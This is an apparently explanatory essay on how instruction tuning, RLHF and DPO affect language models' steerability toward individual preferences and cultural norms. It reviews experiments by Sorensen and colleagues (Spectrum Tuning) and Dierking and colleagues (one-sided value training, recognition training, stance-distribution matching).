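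Sorensen and colleagues compiled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources to measure steerability. Many tasks consist of one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgements about whether remarks are sarcastic. Others consist of poems in a particular form or random draws from an unknown distribution. The model reads a description of the task and some examples, then predicts the next example. The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and kept its best result, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain a poor score.

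Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on tasks with a fixed set of answers, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune these models for. When the researchers repeated the experiment with eight tests of general ability, such as science questions and reading comprehension, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 cases, left it unchanged in 13 and lowered it in 2. (Both sets of published counts fall one short of their total.) The tuned models could evidently still use examples in a prompt, so the losses on the steering tasks have a narrower cause than a general loss of that ability.

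Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create priors too strong for a few examples to override, or that developers train too heavily on tasks with one right answer. An experiment by Goyal and colleagues, which Dierking and colleagues cite, fits the first explanation. During instruction tuning, models at first relied more on information in the prompt that contradicted facts they had memorised, but later relied on it less.

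### Small gaps in accuracy and large gaps in loss

Sorensen and colleagues published detailed figures for the tasks they set aside for testing, including five multiple-choice tasks. The table gives simple averages of those five. The loss is the pretraining loss on the person's actual answer, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Loss, base | Loss, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
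| Gemma 3 12B | 42.0% | 42.7% | 1.53 | 5.08 |
| Qwen3 14B | 45.4% | 44.1% | 1.56 | 4.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 41.1% | 1.64 | 1.69 |

On these tasks, the tuned models gave the right answer about as often as their base models, but the loss roughly tripled for Gemma and Qwen. On the World Values Survey, an international poll, tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent, while its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10.

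Overconfidence can produce this combination. Two models could each choose correctly among four options 40 per cent of the time but have very different losses. If one gives its top choice 40 per cent of the probability and each of the others 20 per cent, its average loss is 1.33, using natural logarithms. If the other gives its top choice 99.7 per cent and each of the others 0.1 per cent, its average loss is 4.15. The published calibration errors fit this explanation. They rose after tuning in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, but fell in four of five for Llama.

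So the loss figures are weaker evidence of lost steerability than they seem. A model that ignored a person's earlier answers and used a default style instead should choose the wrong answer more often, and that didn't happen on average across these five tasks. The drop in accuracy in nearly half of the 76 comparisons is better evidence. Overconfidence is still harmful, because an email program that assigns a probability of 99.7 per cent to one guess about a user's taste will never ask her about it, and has little reason to reconsider when its second guess is at 0.1 per cent.

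The comparison also doesn't show whether a tuned model scores badly because it starts with a poor guess about the person or because it learns too little from each example, since the published scores average over different numbers of examples. Plotting accuracy against the number of examples would separate the two causes. If the tuned model started behind and caught up, its default would be worse but its steerability would be intact.

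### Training models towards one side

Sorensen and colleagues used finished models, so their comparison covers all stages of post-training at once. Dierking and colleagues did the training themselves, so they could track a model's default and its steerability across checkpoints.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end, or pole, of one of six cultural dimensions described by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. One dimension runs from group loyalty to individual autonomy, and another from accepting hierarchy to preferring equal standing. On the uncertainty dimension, for example, a traveller can plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The researchers trained on 1,417 questions and kept the rest, including every question about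 work or family, for testing.

For each dimension they trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which made 12 runs per set-up. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. Then they gave every checkpoint three tests:

- In the default test, the model chose between the two actions with no guidance.
- In the steering test, the prompt described one pole as a principle and ordered the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as a success only if the model followed both poles when told to.
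- In the recognition test, the prompt described a pole and asked which action expressed it. Again the model had to be right about both.

The table shows Llama's results under SFT, averaged over the 12 runs. The default starts at exactly 50 per cent because the researchers trained one copy towards each pole. The last row covers a further round of training on recognition questions alone.

| Stage | Chooses the trained pole by default | Follows both poles when told to | Recognises both poles |
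|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

By the end of SFT, the model chose the pole it was trained to favor on almost every question, even when directly told to choose the opposite. The results were nearly the same for questions about work and family, which it had not seen in training.

The decline was also fast. The share of questions on which Llama followed both poles had fallen from 88 to 27 per cent after 48 updates, each using a single question.

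DPO can make a model's default one-sided without removing its ability to follow a different norm when told to. On GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely at every strength of training, but steering and recognition both stayed above 80 per cent at the gentler setting (β = 0.5). Both fell below 25 per cent at the stronger setting (β = 20). The gentler result roughly fits the selection view, since an instruction could usually override the one-sided default, while the stronger result fits the loss view.

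RLHF moved Llama's default further as β rose, from 52 per cent on the trained pole at β = 5 to 92 per cent at β = 1,000. A shift in this direction is consistent with the exponential formula for the optimum. Disagreement among the simulated raters made surprisingly little difference. At β = 1,000, the default still reached 93 per cent with a quarter of the preferences reversed, and 70 per cent with 45 per cent of them reversed.

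### Ignorance or a fixed answer

Steerability and recognition mostly declined together, and a model that failed to recognise the two poles of a question could rarely be steered on it. Dierking and colleagues therefore class most of the failures as "can't", but they note that this pattern does not prove that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability.

A "can't" failure on this test also doesn't establish that the model has stopped understanding the principles. A model that scores near zero gives the same answer whichever principle the prompt describes. It may no longer understand the principles, or it may understand them but have learned to answer any question of this form with the trained pole. The recognition prompt closely resembles the steering prompt, so that habit could cause low scores on both.

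The models' written answers support the second explanation. The researchers removed the two options, asked Llama to argue from a given viewpoint in its own words, and had another language model rate the result from 1 to 7. A score of 7 means the answer fully took the requested side, and 4 means it was neutral. When asked to argue for the viewpoint opposed to its training, Llama scored 6.28 at the start, 4.89 after 1,314 updates and 5.12 at the end.

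At this stage of training, the model chose the trained option on nearly every multiple-choice question, whatever it was told, but its written answers still leaned towards the side the prompt asked for. It could not have written those arguments without some grasp of the opposing view. The drop from 6.28 is a real loss of steerability, but a far smaller one than the fall from 88 to 0.9 per cent suggests. GPT-4.1 mini stayed steerable for even longer, and its written answers became noticeably harder to steer only at the last two checkpoints.

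The written test is the relevant one for refusal letters, because few users ask a chatbot to choose between two of them.

### Whether the knowledge was hidden or relearned

Recognition training restored steering from 0.9 to 95 per cent without using any steering prompts. Llama passed 90 per cent on both tests after a few updates, and its default stayed mostly where SFT had put it. The default weakened badly only in the run trained to favour short-term over long-term goals, where it ended at 35 per cent.

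The speed of the recovery suggests that the model had the knowledge all along. A short course of two-option questions would presumably not be enough to teach it from scratch what deference to hierarchy involves in offices, schools and families. Steering also recovered on work and family, reaching 94 and 93 per cent, although the recognition training had left out both topics. The model's written answers show that it could still express the opposing view before the recovery began.

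But recognition training supplied the correct answers, so it did more than uncover what was already there. It left Llama better at recognising the poles than it had been before any training, at 94 per cent against 76. Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama towards the views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, using Pew survey questions on which the two groups mostly disagree. At the start, Llama could match the answers to the groups on only 13 per cent of the questions. Recognition training raised this to 64 per cent, which can't be a recovery because the model had never done so well before.

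The Pew results also suggest that the ability to follow a group's positions is only loosely linked to the ability to recognise them. Before SFT, Llama followed both groups' positions on 46 per cent of the political questions but recognised them on only 13 per cent. SFT lowered the share it followed to 31 per cent and raised the share it recognised to 33 per cent.

The training most plausibly restored, and partly taught for the first time, the habit of letting the stated principle decide the answer. The model probably never lost its knowledge of what the principles mean. One could check this by giving the model recognition training on five of the dimensions and testing it on the sixth. If steering returned on the sixth as well, the model must have kept its knowledge of that dimension, because the training could not have taught it.

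An experiment in *Spectrum Tuning* supports the same conclusion on different tasks. Sorensen and colleagues developed a method of training base models on varied data and, as a check, also applied it to models that had already been through ordinary post-training. This reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those models' answers and the true distributions from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for the models trained from base weights. Their average loss on multiple-choice steering tasks also fell, to within 8 per cent of the loss for the models trained from base weights. The training set had 38,800 sequences in batches of 2,048, enough for only about 19 updates to the weights, and the test tasks came from other sources. So little training is unlikely to have rebuilt from scratch an ability that post-training had destroyed.

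### How far the one-sided experiments reach

In these deliberately one-sided runs, the trained pole was the favoured answer to every question, or to most questions when the raters disagreed, and no training prompt included a request for the other pole. Developers of real assistants also train on prompts full of instructions, and their raters tend to prefer replies that follow those instructions. That training pushes the model in the opposite direction, towards using the context.

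The KL penalty in the RLHF runs was also narrower than usual. Dierking and colleagues computed it only on the relative probabilities of the two permitted answers, so it did nothing to keep the rest of the model's behaviour near its starting point. This may explain why, in written answers, the models trained at β = 10 ended up harder to steer than those trained at β = 1,000 (4.31 against 5.38 on the seven-point scale, averaged over both directions), although a smaller β means a stronger penalty. At β = 10 the two answer letters together received only 13 per cent of the probability in the multiple-choice test, down from more than 90 per cent before training, so something had gone wrong with these models besides a change of values.

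Low probability on the letters also affects other results, because a preference between two options may not mean much when the model gives both little probability. For SFT, the researchers checked the six runs in which the letters kept at least 80 per cent of the probability, and steering there reached at most 0.9 per cent. After recognition training, the letters kept at least half the probability in five runs, and steering in those runs averaged 95 per cent. The main findings therefore still hold. But the researchers ran each configuration only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs.

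At least one of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, had already been through its developer's post-training, which may have removed some steerability before the experiments began. The experiments measure only the effect of further training. They show that narrow training can damage steerability, and at what strength, but they cannot show how much a company's chatbot has lost relative to its own base model.

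*AntiPaSTO* (2026) offers a rare comparison of steerability across the training stages of Olmo 3 7B, but its method tries to make the model more or less honest by changing its internal activations instead of its prompt. In the Instruct line, the steering score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the final model. In the Think line, it fell from 4.2 after SFT to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. The drop after DPO in both lines is consistent with the loss view. But the base model scored zero, possibly because it could not follow instructions, so on this measure it had no steerability to lose. The final Think score also shows that a loss at the DPO stage need not be permanent.

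### Training on many answers to the same request

If one-sided targets cause the damage, training on varied ones should avoid it. In Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues propose, each training sequence contains a task description followed by many outputs in random order. The outputs might be one person's answers to a series of questions, or countries of Asia drawn at random. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it, and only the outputs count towards the loss.

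For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. It can narrow that distribution with each further output. A series of terse emails would raise the probability it gives to another terse one, but only as much as the evidence warrants. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers left out the description, so the model had only the examples to work from.

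They applied the method to the three base models and tested them on tasks from new sources. Loss on multiple-choice steering tasks was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy changed less, improving in 3 comparisons, declining in 2 and tying in 10, so the method mostly preserved the base models' ability to name the right answer and improved their probabilities. The resulting answer distributions were closer to the target than the base model's in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally close in 10 and farther away in one.

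The clearest gain was in following a plain description. Sorensen and colleagues gave models 22 tasks, each with many correct answers that a program could check, and collected 100 answers per task. Without examples, the base models usually failed to give a valid answer, while the ordinary tuned models gave valid answers but kept repeating them. The table compares the average number of different valid answers.

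| Model | Better of base and ordinary tuned version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 10.1 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.0 | 37.4 |

But these models are poor assistants. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbot replies, the Gemma version scored 5.9 against 53.8 for Google's own tuned model. It also did about half as well at following precise instructions, such as a word limit. The researchers did not train for chat, so the low scores don't prove that a good assistant has to be narrow. Still, nobody has yet used this method to produce a model that is a good assistant without being narrow, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the two aims may be fundamentally in tension.

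### Setting a target for each point of view

Dierking and colleagues keep the reward and add a constraint. The developer chooses a distribution q, which states how often each point of view should appear. If p is how often each one actually appears in the model's answers, training maximises

E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base) − (1/η) KL(p ‖ q).

The first two terms are the ordinary RLHF objective. The last one charges the model for departing from the target, and a smaller η makes the charge heavier. At the optimum, the share of each point of view s is proportional to

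p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, where α = β/(β + η),

and p_RLHF is the share it would have had under ordinary RLHF. The optimum is a compromise between that share and the target. Within each point of view, the model still prefers the answers with the highest reward.

In the earlier example of warm and brief refusals, where raters split 55 to 45, ordinary RLHF at β = 50 reduced the brief one from half of the replies to about one in 23,000. If the developer instead sets the target at the raters' split and η at 1, the brief refusal appears 40 per cent of the time. Raising β further hardly changes this, because as β grows without limit, the share of each point of view approaches a fixed value above zero. With a very large η, the reward could still reduce the minority's share almost to zero.

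Stance-distribution matching, the practical version of the method, uses a language model to judge which prompts raise the issue and where each answer falls on a seven-point scale. Dierking and colleagues tried it twice on a small Llama model, each time rewarding one pole of one dimension while setting a target for another. In one run, rewarding competitive achievement raised the model's default towards it from 43 to 97 per cent, while divergence from the target on attitudes to hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, which rewarded indulgence, divergence from the target on individualism fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both dimensions and the two aims conflicted. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary and leave it to later work to test whether the method preserves steerability.

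### Whether collapse is a choice

The two remedies make it hard to argue that further training always flattens a model. The effect depends on the answers the model is trained on. Spectrum Tuning and the one-sided SFT runs both train a model to reproduce supplied answers, with much the same loss function, but Spectrum Tuning used varied answers while the SFT answers always took the same side, and the results were opposite. In the ablations, the version of Spectrum Tuning closest to ordinary SFT, which counts only the first output in each sequence toward the loss, matched target distributions as well as the full method did but was worse at producing different valid answers from examples.

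Like the Olmo 3 checkpoints, this suggests that preference data itself is not entirely to blame, since a preference objective with an explicit target can preserve minority views. But ordinary preference fine-tuning has no such target, and a developer who adds one has to decide whose customs to include.

A target for overall proportions would not by itself protect a context-sensitive norm. Stance-distribution matching pools the answers to all relevant prompts, so a model can meet the target by being one-sided on each question, as long as the sides balance across questions. Suppose a developer wanted a third of all refusals to offer condolences because a third of the hosts were in mourning. A model could meet that target exactly while offering the condolences to the wrong hosts, such as people giving parties. To prevent this, the developer would need a separate target for each kind of host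 and, as with an ordinary reward model, training data that identifies the host.
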